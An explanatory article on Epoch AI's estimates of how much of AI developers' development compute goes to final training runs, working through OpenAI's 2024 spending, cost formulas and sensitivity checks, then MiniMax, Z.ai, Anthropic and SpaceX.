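# Epoch AI's estimates of final training run compute and total development compute

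## What a final training run includes and what it leaves out

Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in artificial intelligence, including how much computing power, or compute, companies use to build their models. It separates the compute used in final training runs from development compute, though public discussion often merges the two. A final training run is the pre-training and post-training computation that directly produced a released model. Development compute, which Epoch calls research and development (R&D) compute, is all the computing a company uses to develop models in a given period, including final runs. Epoch estimates that final runs accounted for roughly 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on development compute in 2024.

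A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a model or its developer falls under a legal duty. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), it is usually used to identify models for notification and closer scrutiny. If a rule counts only the final run, it can leave out most of the compute used to develop a model, and two models with the same legal total may have taken very different amounts of compute to develop.

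### From first idea to release

Companies seldom share their records of how they developed a model, but Kyutai, a privately funded research laboratory, did so for Moshi, a speech model for real-time conversation. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu et al., 2026) analyzes the logs of 3,534 training runs from the nine-month project.

The team first tried alternative architectures (ways of arranging the network's parts) in many runs of moderate size. After settling on a general design, the team repeated training with different hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before a run begins. Design and tuning, including dead ends, took 71 percent of the compute. Debugging and failed runs, whose models performed too poorly to inform the tuning, took almost 14 percent. Another 11 percent went to safety analyses and to ablations, runs in which researchers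 remove one ingredient to see how much it contributed. Training the final version of each component took less than 4 percent.

Moshi is an unusual case, so these proportions do not carry over to other models. It took a new approach to speech, which required more compute to develop. López-Rauhut and colleagues put the total compute for the main model at about 40 times that of its final training, compared with about 6.5 times for the more conventional language model it started from. The logs also show that most of the compute went to larger runs, with some 13 percent of the runs using nearly 89 percent of it.

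Developers of large language models also run other kinds of experiments. In scaling-law runs, they train a series of models of different sizes and fit a curve that predicts how a bigger one would perform. One such study, *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025), needed more than 450 runs to relate performance to three variables, but the models were small enough that the project took only about 3,000 hours of chip time. Derisking runs are trial runs that prepare for the final one. Companies also test individual ideas long before they commit to a design. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year.

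Some of the training data may come from another model. For Moshi, Kyutai trained a separate text-to-speech system to turn written scripts into spoken dialogue, and used 20,000 hours of this synthetic speech in the last stage of training. Epoch AI counts pre-training and post-training toward a model's training compute but excludes ancillary uses such as synthetic data generation. For the language model phi-4, which Epoch regards as an extreme case, generating the data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) leaves open whether the compute used to train a large model should also count when that model writes the data for a smaller one.

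A final training run starts with pre-training, which for a language model means adjusting the network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Post-training then refines the model, for example to make it answer questions in conversation or work through problems in steps. According to Epoch AI, most language models until recently received about 100 times as much pre-training as post-training. Methods for training "reasoning" models, which arrived around September 2024, have made post-training a fast-growing part of the total. Denain and Wu (2026) include both stages in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. When a company releases both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, they count the base model's training once.

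If a company trains a model in full but never releases it, the training run counts only toward development compute, however large it was. Whether a run counts as final therefore depends partly on a commercial decision about release. Denain and Wu also omit models that a company served directly to customers without a public release, though they doubt that this changes their results much.

| Use of compute | In the final training run? | In development compute? |
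|---|---|---|
| Small experiments and tests of ideas | No | Yes |
| Scaling-law runs | No | Yes |
| Derisking runs | No | Yes |
| Ablations | No | Yes |
| Debugging and failed runs | No | Yes |
| Synthetic data generation | No | Yes |
| Pre-training of a released model | Yes | Yes |
| Post-training of a released model | Yes | Yes |
| Training of models never released | No | Yes |
| Answering customers' requests | No | No |

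The last row is inference for customers, which means running the finished model for the people who use it. It can be the smaller part of a developer's compute bill. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, most of it went to research and development and an estimated less than a third to serving customers. The boundary of this category is not exact, because cloud companies also host their partners' models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that the treatment of this hosted use may shift the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by around 10 to 25 percent. Developers also use inference during development, to write synthetic data or to produce the attempts that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward)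 then scores, and that computing counts as development.

### From operations to dollars

Financial reports give compute in dollars, while researchers usually estimate a training run's compute in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. For a standard language model, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) times the number of training tokens, counting a token each time it is used.

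Two more quantities link that total to a price. A GPU-hour is one AI chip rented for one hour. Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves, and it stays below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large training runs.

Epoch AI records two estimates for Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, which can be checked against each other. The rule of thumb, with 2 trillion training tokens, gives 8.4×10^23 FLOP. Meta's reported 1.72 million GPU-hours, at the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 40 percent, give 7.7×10^23 FLOP. The two differ by less than a tenth, so such estimates are sound where a developer publishes the inputs.

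To get a cost, Denain and Wu divide the FLOP by what one chip accomplishes in an hour, then multiply by the rental price:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Suppose a run of 10^26 FLOP uses chips with a peak of 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second, the figure Denain and Wu use for Nvidia's H800 at 16-bit precision. At 35 percent utilisation, each chip performs about 3.46×10^14 useful operations per second. Multiplying by 3,600, the number of seconds in an hour, gives about 1.25×10^18 per hour. The run then takes about 80 million GPU-hours, which is a little over a month on 100,000 chips. At 2 dollars per GPU-hour, it costs about 160 million dollars.

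The estimated cost depends heavily on the assumptions. For pre-training, Denain and Wu allow utilisation between 15 and 35 percent and prices between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour, which puts the cost of 10^26 FLOP between about $120 million and $560 million. The price range is realistic, since one-year rentals of Nvidia's H100 chip fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2s through 2024, according to Epoch AI. Reinforcement learning costs more per operation than pre-training because the model spends much of the time generating text, which uses the chips less fully. Numerical precision also affects the cost, since chips work faster on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones.

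A share of spending differs from a share of FLOP because utilisation differs between activities. Experiments leave chips idle between jobs, and crashes and debugging waste more time, so Denain and Wu expect a dollar of experiments to buy fewer operations than a dollar of final training. If experiments ran at half the utilisation of final runs, a company that spent a tenth of its development budget on final runs would perform about 18 percent of its development FLOP in them. Epoch's estimates are in dollars, so they would need a similar adjustment before being used to set a legal threshold in FLOP.

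### One model or one company's year

Development compute can also be measured for a single model or for a company. A model's total includes all the compute that led to it, from the first exploratory run to release, however many years that took. López-Rauhut and colleagues measured this for Moshi. A company's total for a year covers everything its researchers ran that year, including work on several models at once, models that were never released, and basic research that may be useful later or never. Epoch estimates the company's total and compares it with the cost of final runs for models released in roughly the same period.

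The company's total spending is easier to find because it appears in investor documents and stock-exchange filings. Outsiders can't see how to divide it among models, and even the company probably couldn't do so cleanly. For example, an experiment on data quality may improve five later models, and any split of its cost among them would be an accounting convention.

The two measures can move in opposite directions, as they probably did for GPT-5. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5's final run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. But Epoch thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5 was probably higher, because OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. This inference is reasonable, but it is less direct than a count from logs like Kyutai's because it uses a company's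 overall spending to support a claim about one model.

In Epoch's earlier work, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated the full development cost of GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. They had no direct figures for most of the experiments, so they multiplied the compute of each final run by an assumed factor, which ranged from 1.2 to 4 with a median of 2.2. For GPT-4, the final run cost about $40 million in hardware and energy, and the factor contributed to an estimate of about $90 million in hardware cost for the whole of development.

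Cottier and colleagues based the factor on four pieces of evidence. The smaller versions of GPT-3 showed that at least 14 percent of the compute fell outside the main run. They treated this as a minimum because it excluded failures and other experiments. For BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, the smaller versions accounted for about 63 percent of the compute. The developers of OPT-175B estimated their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. An earlier study of Meta's AI infrastructure found a 1:2 ratio of experimentation to training, with some tuning and retraining counted as training. Cottier and colleagues set the upper limit of 4 by judgement, because they considered it plausible that several large experiments would precede a final run.

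This is weak evidence for a general ratio, and some of the figures are probably too low. OPT-175B was an attempt to replicate GPT-3, so its developers started with a design that already worked. Judging from the Moshi logs, such projects seem to need far less experimentation than new ones. The BLOOM figure has a different weakness because it counts the smaller versions as development work on the largest. Denain and Wu's method would count each publicly released version as a separate model with its own final run.

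A factor of 2.2 would make the final run about 45 percent of a model's development compute, far above the 10 percent that Epoch later estimated for OpenAI. The gap does not by itself show that the share fell over time, because the estimates differ in scope. Cottier and colleagues measured the development of a single model and excluded fine-tuning from the final run. The later estimates cover all of a company's development spending in a period and count post-training as part of the final run. Including fine-tuning should, if anything, raise the final run's share, so the lower figure must be at least partly due to the wider total, a real change in how companies work, or error in either estimate.

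## Estimating how OpenAI's 2024 compute spending was divided

The development total behind Epoch's 10 percent figure comes from financial documents that OpenAI prepared for investors. Epoch estimated the cost of the final training runs itself, because OpenAI does not publish those costs.

### The total

The documents date from September 2024, and journalists saw them soon afterwards. Epoch AI took three figures for 2024 from the press reports: $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over multiple years. OpenAI rented nearly all its chips that year, so these are rental costs and exclude what cloud companies paid to build the data centres. Epoch excludes inference and counts the other two as development, since outsiders do not know how OpenAI separates training from research.

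Amortising a cost means spreading it over several years in the accounts. If the $1 billion was only one year's share, OpenAI used more than $1 billion of research compute in 2024. Epoch assumes the cost was spread over two years, which makes the full cost $2 billion and brings development compute to $5 billion.

The two-year schedule is a guess. In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI says that the meaning of the research figure is not entirely clear and that it chose two years for simplicity. Doubling the charge is also correct only if all of it came from research done in 2024, but a two-year schedule would normally include half of 2023's research spending as well. If research spending tripled from 2023 to 2024, a charge of $1 billion would imply about $1.5 billion of spending in 2024, and development compute would come to $4.5 billion.

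The $3 billion figure for training could also be too low. In *OpenAI Must Scale a Massive Money Mountain*, Siegler suspected that OpenAI's profit projections spread the cost of training over several years too. If the $3 billion was only one year's share of that cost, the true total was higher. But Siegler was commenting on a forecast for 2026, which is weak evidence about the 2024 figure.

Press reports agree more closely on training spending than on inference spending. *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet* summarises a mid-2024 report that put training, including data, at $3 billion and inference at about $4 billion. By October, the investor documents put training at about $3 billion and inference at $2 billion, according to TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI’s Wild Financial Position*. The disagreement does not affect the final-run share, which excludes inference, but it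 matters for some of Epoch's broader claims from the same data.

### Which models to count

OpenAI pays for a training run months before it releases the model. To allow for this, Epoch compares OpenAI's 2024 spending with the models it released or announced from about the end of March 2024 to the end of March 2025. The main ones are GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, the video generator Sora Turbo and the reasoning model o3, which OpenAI previewed in December 2024.

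Epoch calls this window a rough heuristic. It probably fits GPT-4.5 well, since Epoch thinks the training run lasted from May to September 2024, and OpenAI released the model in early 2025. It may fit GPT-4o less well, because OpenAI released that model in May 2024 and could have done part of the training in 2023. The choice of window matters mostly because of GPT-4.5, which accounts for about four-fifths of the estimated final-run spending. If Epoch had counted only models released during 2024, final runs' share of compute spending would have fallen to about 2 percent.

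### The cost of the final runs

Epoch had better evidence about the size of GPT-4.5's cluster and the length of its run than about its FLOP, so it estimated the rental cost directly. This avoids any assumption about utilisation, because a rented chip costs the same whether it is busy or waiting. For each input, Epoch gave a low value (the 10th percentile) and a high one (the 90th):

- 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, judging from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third-party estimate
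- 90 to 165 days of training
- $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, around a typical market price of $2

The natural midpoint of such a range is the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the low and high values. The midpoints are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per GPU-hour. That is about 185 million GPU-hours (63,000 × 122 × 24), which cost about $390 million.

Epoch has also used other cost figures for GPT-4.5. Its article on GPT-5 uses a pre-training cost of around $200 million as an illustration, but in a note to that passage Epoch expects GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than xAI's Grok 4, which it puts at about $500 million. The $390 million estimate lies between these figures and is the only one for which Epoch gives the inputs.

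For the other models, Epoch estimated FLOP and converted them to dollars with the cost formula given earlier.

| Model | Epoch's range | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10^25 to 5×10^25 FLOP | 2.2×10^25 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | 3.2×10^24 |
| Sora Turbo | 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 |
| Reasoning models (o1, o3 and variants) | 1 to 30 percent of their base models' compute | 1.4×10^24 |
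| Other models, mainly updates of GPT-4o | 1 to 100 percent of GPT-4o's compute | 2.2×10^24 |

The midpoints add up to about 3.9×10^25 FLOP, which would cost a little over $60 million at 35 percent utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. Epoch's published share implies about $90 million. Some difference is expected because adding midpoints understates the total when some ranges are very wide, and the high end of Sora Turbo's range is 100 times the low end.

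GPT-4.5 and the other models together account for about $480 million, or 9.6 percent of $5 billion. Denain and Wu report this share and round it to 10 percent.

### How far the result can move

The table below changes one part of the calculation at a time. The rows that set several inputs to their extremes are corner cases, not Epoch's uncertainty interval.

| Assumption | Final runs | Development compute | Final-run share |
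|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's central case | $480 million | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| No adjustment for amortisation | $480 million | $4 billion | 12% |
| Four-year amortisation | $480 million | $7 billion | 7% |
| Every GPT-4.5 input low | $220 million | $5 billion | 4% |
| Every GPT-4.5 input high | $1.28 billion | $5 billion | 26% |
| Every other model's FLOP high | $760 million | $5 billion | 15% |

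Amortisation matters less than the uncertainty about GPT-4.5's cost. That training run would cost $130 million if all three inputs were at the low end of their ranges, and almost $1.2 billion if all were at the high end. Either extreme is unlikely, particularly because a company with a larger cluster can finish the same training sooner. If the inputs vary independently and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the middle 80 percent of cost estimates for GPT-4.5 fall between about $205 million and $750 million. The final-run share would then be between 6 and 17 percent.

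An estimate based on chips instead of dollars falls in the upper part of that range. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing capacity at the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. If capacity grew at a constant percentage rate, it averaged about 214,000 over 2024, or some 1.9 billion H100-hours. If development's share of chip time matched its share of compute spending, about 74 percent, the final runs used around 16 percent of development chip time.

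The two methods disagree because OpenAI's total compute spending divided by those chip-hours is about $3.60 an hour, well above the $2.12 used for GPT-4.5. OpenAI may have paid more for the GPT-4.5 cluster than Epoch assumed, or its spending may have covered storage and other services as well as chips. Epoch's estimate of the fleet could also be too low. A share in the low or middle teens is therefore quite possible, and the estimate is too uncertain to justify the decimal in 9.6 percent.

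It is much harder to reach an estimate in which final training runs account for most development compute spending. Even if that spending was only $4 billion, final runs would have to have cost more than $2 billion, but taking the high value for every GPT-4.5 input gives only $1.28 billion.

### What the residual can hide

Subtracting $480 million from $5 billion leaves a residual of about $4.5 billion. Epoch did not observe how OpenAI used this compute, and it has no separate figures for experiments, data generation or basic research. The residual also includes large runs that OpenAI abandoned and final runs for models not released by the end of March 2025. An error in Epoch's cost estimate for GPT-4.5 would change the residual too. For example, if that run cost $400 million more than Epoch estimates, the residual would be $400 million smaller.

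Epoch published the estimate under the headline "Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments". Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) repeats the claim and contrasts experiments with both inference and training runs. The claim goes further than the calculation, which only separates the final training runs of released models from all other development compute.

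In October 2025, a participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change* raised this problem. They asked whether the "unreleased models" in Epoch's description included GPT-5, which was still unreleased in 2024, and how often OpenAI aborted training runs or found the results disappointing. They also objected that the estimate does not separate fundamental research, which may take years to produce benefits, from work that OpenAI can quickly turn into products. Another participant replied that "fundamental research" is a fuzzy category and that the leading companies are clearly doing "a bit of everything". That is probably true, but it leaves the residual as a mixture of unknown proportions.

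A better defence of Epoch is that its headline is wrong only if more than about $1.1 billion of the residual went to something other than experiments, which is roughly the cost of three runs like GPT-4.5. This is because OpenAI's total compute spending, including inference, was about $6.8 billion on Epoch's figures, so experiments needed more than $3.4 billion to be most of it. GPT-5 alone could not account for the $1.1 billion, since its final run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Several abandoned or unreleased runs, together with a large amount of data generation, could account for it.

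The claim is more likely to hold if it covers only development compute. Experiments would then need to account for $2.5 billion to be a majority, and they would fall short only if other work in the residual cost about as much as five GPT-4.5 training runs. Five such undisclosed runs in one year seem unlikely, given the size of OpenAI's fleet. In 2026 Epoch narrowed its finding to say that most of OpenAI's development compute went to research and experiments.

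The broader headline claim also depends on the cost of inference, which is disputed. In November 2025 the independent journalist Ed Zitron, in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI had spent $3.76 billion on inference with Microsoft's cloud service in 2024, about twice Epoch's figure. With that figure, total compute spending would be nearly $8.8 billion, and experiments would account for barely more than half of it even if the entire residual had gone to them. If development compute was also $4 billion instead of $5 billion, the residual would be less than half of the total.

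The leaked figures implied 2024 revenue of at least $2.5 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the later audited figure of $3.7 billion. *Credit Where Credit Is Due* criticises Zitron for insisting that other outlets had greatly inflated OpenAI's sales. But the revenue calculation relied on payments to Microsoft, so its failure does not show that the inference figure was wrong.

### The audited accounts

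In 2024, OpenAI's research and development expense was $7.81 billion and its total costs were $12.48 billion, according to figures from its audited accounts that Zitron published in June 2026 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. People familiar with the matter confirmed the figures to the Financial Times, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026).

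These figures give some support to the investor documents, which Epoch had warned were not completely reliable because they used projections for the last quarter of the year. *OpenAI sees $5 billion loss in 2024 and soaring sales* (Ma, 2024) reported that the documents forecast revenue of $3.7 billion and a loss of about $5 billion before stock-based pay. Audited revenue matched the forecast. The audited operating loss was $8.78 billion, but OpenAI told investors that it had granted $4.4 billion in stock-based pay that year, according to The Information, a technology news outlet. Excluding that pay, the loss was about $4.4 billion, fairly close to the forecast.

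The $7.81 billion research and development expense covers researchers' salaries and stock, data, and other costs as well as compute. If OpenAI charged all its development compute to the year in which it used it, that compute cost at most $7.81 billion, and final runs costing $480 million would be at least 6 percent of it. Under the same condition, four-year amortisation is implausible, because $7 billion of compute would leave only about $800 million for research staff, their stock awards and data.

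Epoch's $5 billion is below the ceiling but looks slightly high against OpenAI's total costs. Adding $1.8 billion for inference, $4.4 billion for stock, and the $700 million for salaries and $500 million for data that TheWrap listed from the investor documents brings the sum to $12.4 billion. That leaves less than $100 million for everything else, including Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, which alone was several hundred million dollars. A development total of $4 billion would leave about $1.1 billion, which is more believable. This is a mild reason to prefer a final-run share of 11 or 12 percent over 9.6 percent, though the salary and data figures are projections.

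However, the accounts do not resolve the question of amortisation. If OpenAI also spread the cost of research compute over several years in its audited accounts, they would include only the 2024 instalment, and $4 billion of expense would be consistent with $5 billion of use. The published figures also do not show how much OpenAI spent on GPT-4.5 or any other final training run, so they can be used to check only the estimated total. Zitron gives OpenAI's research and development payments to Microsoft only for 2025, when they made up 55 percent of research and development expense. If the proportion was the same in 2024, that year's payments would have been about $4.3 billion.

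## Repeating the estimate for other companies and later years

Epoch's 10 percent figure covers only OpenAI in one year. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed in their prospectuses what they had spent on development compute. They also publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate what the final runs cost. In March, Denain and Wu used the prospectuses to repeat the calculation for both companies.

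### MiniMax and Z.ai

Neither prospectus covered all of 2025, so Denain and Wu used each company's spending over the most recent four quarters available. They compared it with the cost of models released in a window that began and ended one quarter later, as in the OpenAI estimate.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
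| Development compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final-run share | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| Residual | $4.5 billion | $109 million | $189 million |

The FLOP counts for the Chinese models come mostly from Epoch's database. Where a developer had disclosed too little, Denain and Wu set a range they thought 90 percent likely to contain the true value. They then simulated the total cost of the final runs 50,000 times, each time drawing a utilisation, a rental price and any missing FLOP counts at random from their ranges.

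Each draw used the same utilisation and price for every model. This is a cautious choice because it stops a high guess for one model from cancelling a low guess for another. Even for a model with a known FLOP count, the ranges for pre-training utilisation and price make the cost uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction. Applied to Z.ai's 12.3 percent, that uncertainty would give a share of about 6 to 25 percent.

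MiniMax's result depends heavily on one product, the video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that its final run cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They consider this reasonable because the Hailuo products brought in 32.7 percent of MiniMax's 2025 revenue, and companies tend to spend more on training their most important models, but revenue share is a loose guide to the cost of a single run. At the top of the range, final runs would account for almost half of MiniMax's development compute.

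Without the Hailuo models, final training runs' share of MiniMax's development compute falls to 12.2 percent, close to Z.ai's. Denain and Wu call this a lower bound because they removed Hailuo's final runs but left its experiments in the development total. If Hailuo took a third of development compute, in line with its share of revenue, the final-run share for the rest of MiniMax's work would be about 18 percent.

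The published figures for Hailuo 02 are also inconsistent. Denain and Wu say that its $18 million was about 40 percent of MiniMax's final-run total, but their headline share implies a final-run total of $32 million, which would make it 56 percent. If 40 percent is right, the final-run total was $45 million and the final-run share was 32 percent.

### Doubts about the spending totals

The development totals should be the more reliable half of the calculation because they come from company documents, but a separate Epoch AI page gives different figures from the same prospectuses. Denain and Wu put MiniMax's development compute at $141 million for the last quarter of 2024 and the first three quarters of 2025. The other page gives a higher figure, $142 million, for the first three quarters of 2025 alone.

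The two figures cannot both be right if they count the same costs. MiniMax was certainly buying compute in 2024, when its operating expenses nearly tripled to $290 million, mainly because it spent more on cloud services for training. If its spending in the missing quarter matched the average of the next three, the four-quarter total would be about $189 million. Final runs would then make up 17 percent of the total if they cost $32 million, or 24 percent if they cost $45 million.

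The figures for Z.ai are compatible only if its compute spending rose more than fivefold from the second half of 2024 to the first half of 2025. Epoch AI gives $183 million for the first half of 2025, which leaves $33 million of Denain and Wu's total for the second half of 2024. The $183 million figure is at least possible, since Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives total research and development expenses of 1.59 billion yuan for the first half of 2025, or about $221 million at the exchange rate Denain and Wu use. If Z.ai had spent half as much on compute in late 2024 as in early 2025, its final-run share would be just under 10 percent.

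Z.ai's $216 million total also leaves out development spending on equipment that Z.ai owns or leases. It covers only fees to outside compute providers, because the prospectus does not list the equipment spending separately. Denain and Wu think the omission is minor because Z.ai seems to do most of its development on rented machines. Correcting it would lower the final runs' share of the total, since their method already prices every final run as if Z.ai had rented the chips. MiniMax uses only cloud services, so its total does not have this gap.

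Denain and Wu also give two different utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning in the final runs, 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. At the midpoint, the appendix range makes each operation about three times as expensive. The published results probably use the appendix range, because the appendix describes the simulation in detail. If reinforcement learning made up 5 percent of a run's FLOP, using the main-text range would cut the run's cost by about a fifth and lower Z.ai's share to about 10 percent. If it made up only 1 percent, the cost would fall by about 5 percent.

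Most of these corrections would lower the shares, so they don't change the main finding that both companies used most of their development compute for something other than the final runs of released models. But they weaken the comparison between the two companies.

### Do followers need fewer experiments?

A company at the frontier has many plausible research directions and must use compute to find out which ones work at scale. A company further behind can learn from the leaders' publications, from rumours and from the behaviour of their models. It can also train on text that those models generate, which is called distillation. Even knowing that something is possible can help. Denain and Wu infer that followers should be able to skip much of the experimentation, so the final training run should make up a larger share of their compute. If this catch-up hypothesis is right, a follower could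 match a leading model for a fraction of what the leader spent.

MiniMax fits the prediction. Denain and Wu also cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax ran a distillation campaign against Claude, collecting more than 13 million exchanges. Distillation would tend to raise the final training run's share of total development compute, because the company being copied supplies the compute that generates the data.

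Z.ai is an exception, since its share is close to OpenAI's although it spent less than a twentieth as much on development. It may have used distillation too. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu consider this weak evidence, because a model could learn to do so from AI-written text on the web.

Three companies would be too few to test the hypothesis even with exact figures. The difference between MiniMax and Z.ai could come from the estimate for one video model or from the disputed spending totals. Uncertainty about utilisation and rental prices probably affects both Chinese companies in the same way, so it matters less to that difference. It matters more in the comparison with OpenAI, because Epoch estimated GPT-4.5's cost from the number of chips and the length of the run.

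The final-run share is also an imperfect measure of how much a follower saves, because it compares a company's other development work with its own final runs, not with the leader's experiments. Z.ai's residual was about $189 million, roughly 4 percent of OpenAI's. A follower could therefore avoid most of the leader's exploration and still have the same final-run share as the leader, if its final runs were smaller by the same proportion.

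Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* draws a firmer conclusion from the same two companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (which it calls by its older name, Zhipu AI). It argues that they still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not removed the cost of experimenting. That is probably right, though the residual contains more than experiments, and nobody knows what the two companies would have spent without others to learn from. The article adds that even a company that understood a rival's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader kept advancing.

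### OpenAI in 2025

OpenAI's final-run share probably changed after 2024, because its development spending rose while its flagship model became cheaper to train. Epoch AI attributes the smaller final run of GPT-5, released in August 2025, to new reasoning methods, which made post-training far more productive. In Epoch's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training.

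OpenAI could have spent the savings on much more post-training, or applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks either option would have required more experiments and more high-quality data than OpenAI had time for. Trials take longer and cost more on a larger model, and OpenAI was under competitive pressure because Anthropic's models had been consistently outperforming its own at coding. On this account, the need for experiments limited how large the final run could usefully be.

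Epoch expected the dip to be temporary. In September 2025 it estimated that post-training compute could not keep growing at its recent rate for much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. If so, the final-run share rises and falls with the release cycle, and one year's share does not reliably predict the next year's.

Epoch projected from press reports that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on development compute in 2025, but that figure now looks too low. According to the audited accounts that Zitron published, OpenAI recorded $10.59 billion of payments to Microsoft as research and development expense that year. Zitron thinks this is most likely the cost of training OpenAI's models. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* treats the accounts as reported rather than filed because they became public through a journalist, not a regulator.

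The payments to Microsoft may include services other than computing, but they leave out anything OpenAI paid to other cloud companies. The total research and development expense of $19.18 billion, about 2.5 times the 2024 figure, is an upper limit. If spending on development compute, which was $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, grew at the same rate, it reached roughly $10 billion to $12 billion in 2025.

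With development compute at $10.6 billion, final runs would have had to cost more than $1 billion to keep a 10 percent share, which is more than two and a half times the estimate for GPT-4.5. If they cost $480 million, as in the 2024 calculation, the share would have fallen to 4.5 percent. The share therefore probably fell, but the size of GPT-5's run in FLOP does not prove it. Under Denain and Wu's utilisation ranges, a reinforcement learning operation costs two to seven times as much as a pre-training operation, so GPT-5 could have used fewer operations than GPT-4.5 and still cost about as much.

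### Anthropic and SpaceX

Denain and Wu hoped that stock-market listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would supply the data for more estimates. Anthropic's figures for 2025 first came from The Information, which reported that the company had spent $4.1 billion on training its models. Epoch AI takes this to be all of Anthropic's spending on development compute. The same article gave a gross margin of 40 percent on revenue of $4.5 billion, from which Epoch infers that serving customers cost the remaining 60 percent, or $2.7 billion. Development would then have been about 60 percent of Anthropic's total compute spending of $6.8 billion.

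Anthropic's amended prospectus, published in November 2026, makes that total plausible. It reports "compute and infrastructure" expense of $4.38 billion for the first nine months of 2025, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. A total of $6.8 billion for the year would leave $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter, about 18 percent more than in the third.

The same expense line cannot confirm the split between development and serving customers, because it combines the two. Sacra declines to calculate a gross margin from it for this reason, and Downing's finding that most of the expense went to development is therefore partly an estimate. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the total for the first half of 2026 was up from $2.334 billion a year earlier to $8.945 billion. If Downing's finding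 is right, Anthropic spent more on development compute in those six months than the $4.1 billion reported for the whole of 2025. Calculating the final runs' share would also require the cost of training each Claude model, which a company-wide expense line does not list separately.

Spending has also become a less reliable guide to the amount of computing. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Part of the latest increase reflects higher prices. Anthropic had bought compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Sacra puts those purchases at $5 billion. An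 estimate that priced Anthropic's final runs at an average market rate could be far off, depending on which contracts supplied the chips.

SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, poses a different difficulty because it both develops models and rents chips to a competitor. Its AI division, SpaceXAI, agreed to rent Anthropic more than 300 megawatts of capacity at its Colossus 1 data centre, with roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips. According to IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026), Anthropic can use them for both training and inference. SpaceX's cost of running that site is therefore not its own development spending, and adding it to Anthropic's rent would count the same computing twice.

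In its estimates of who uses AI chips, Epoch AI assigns SpaceXAI the computing capacity of its parent company, SpaceX, except what SpaceX rents to others. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX’s AI Profit*, attributes SpaceX's first profit as a public company to its AI business, but profit does not measure how much computing went into SpaceXAI's own models.

### Coding agents as development compute

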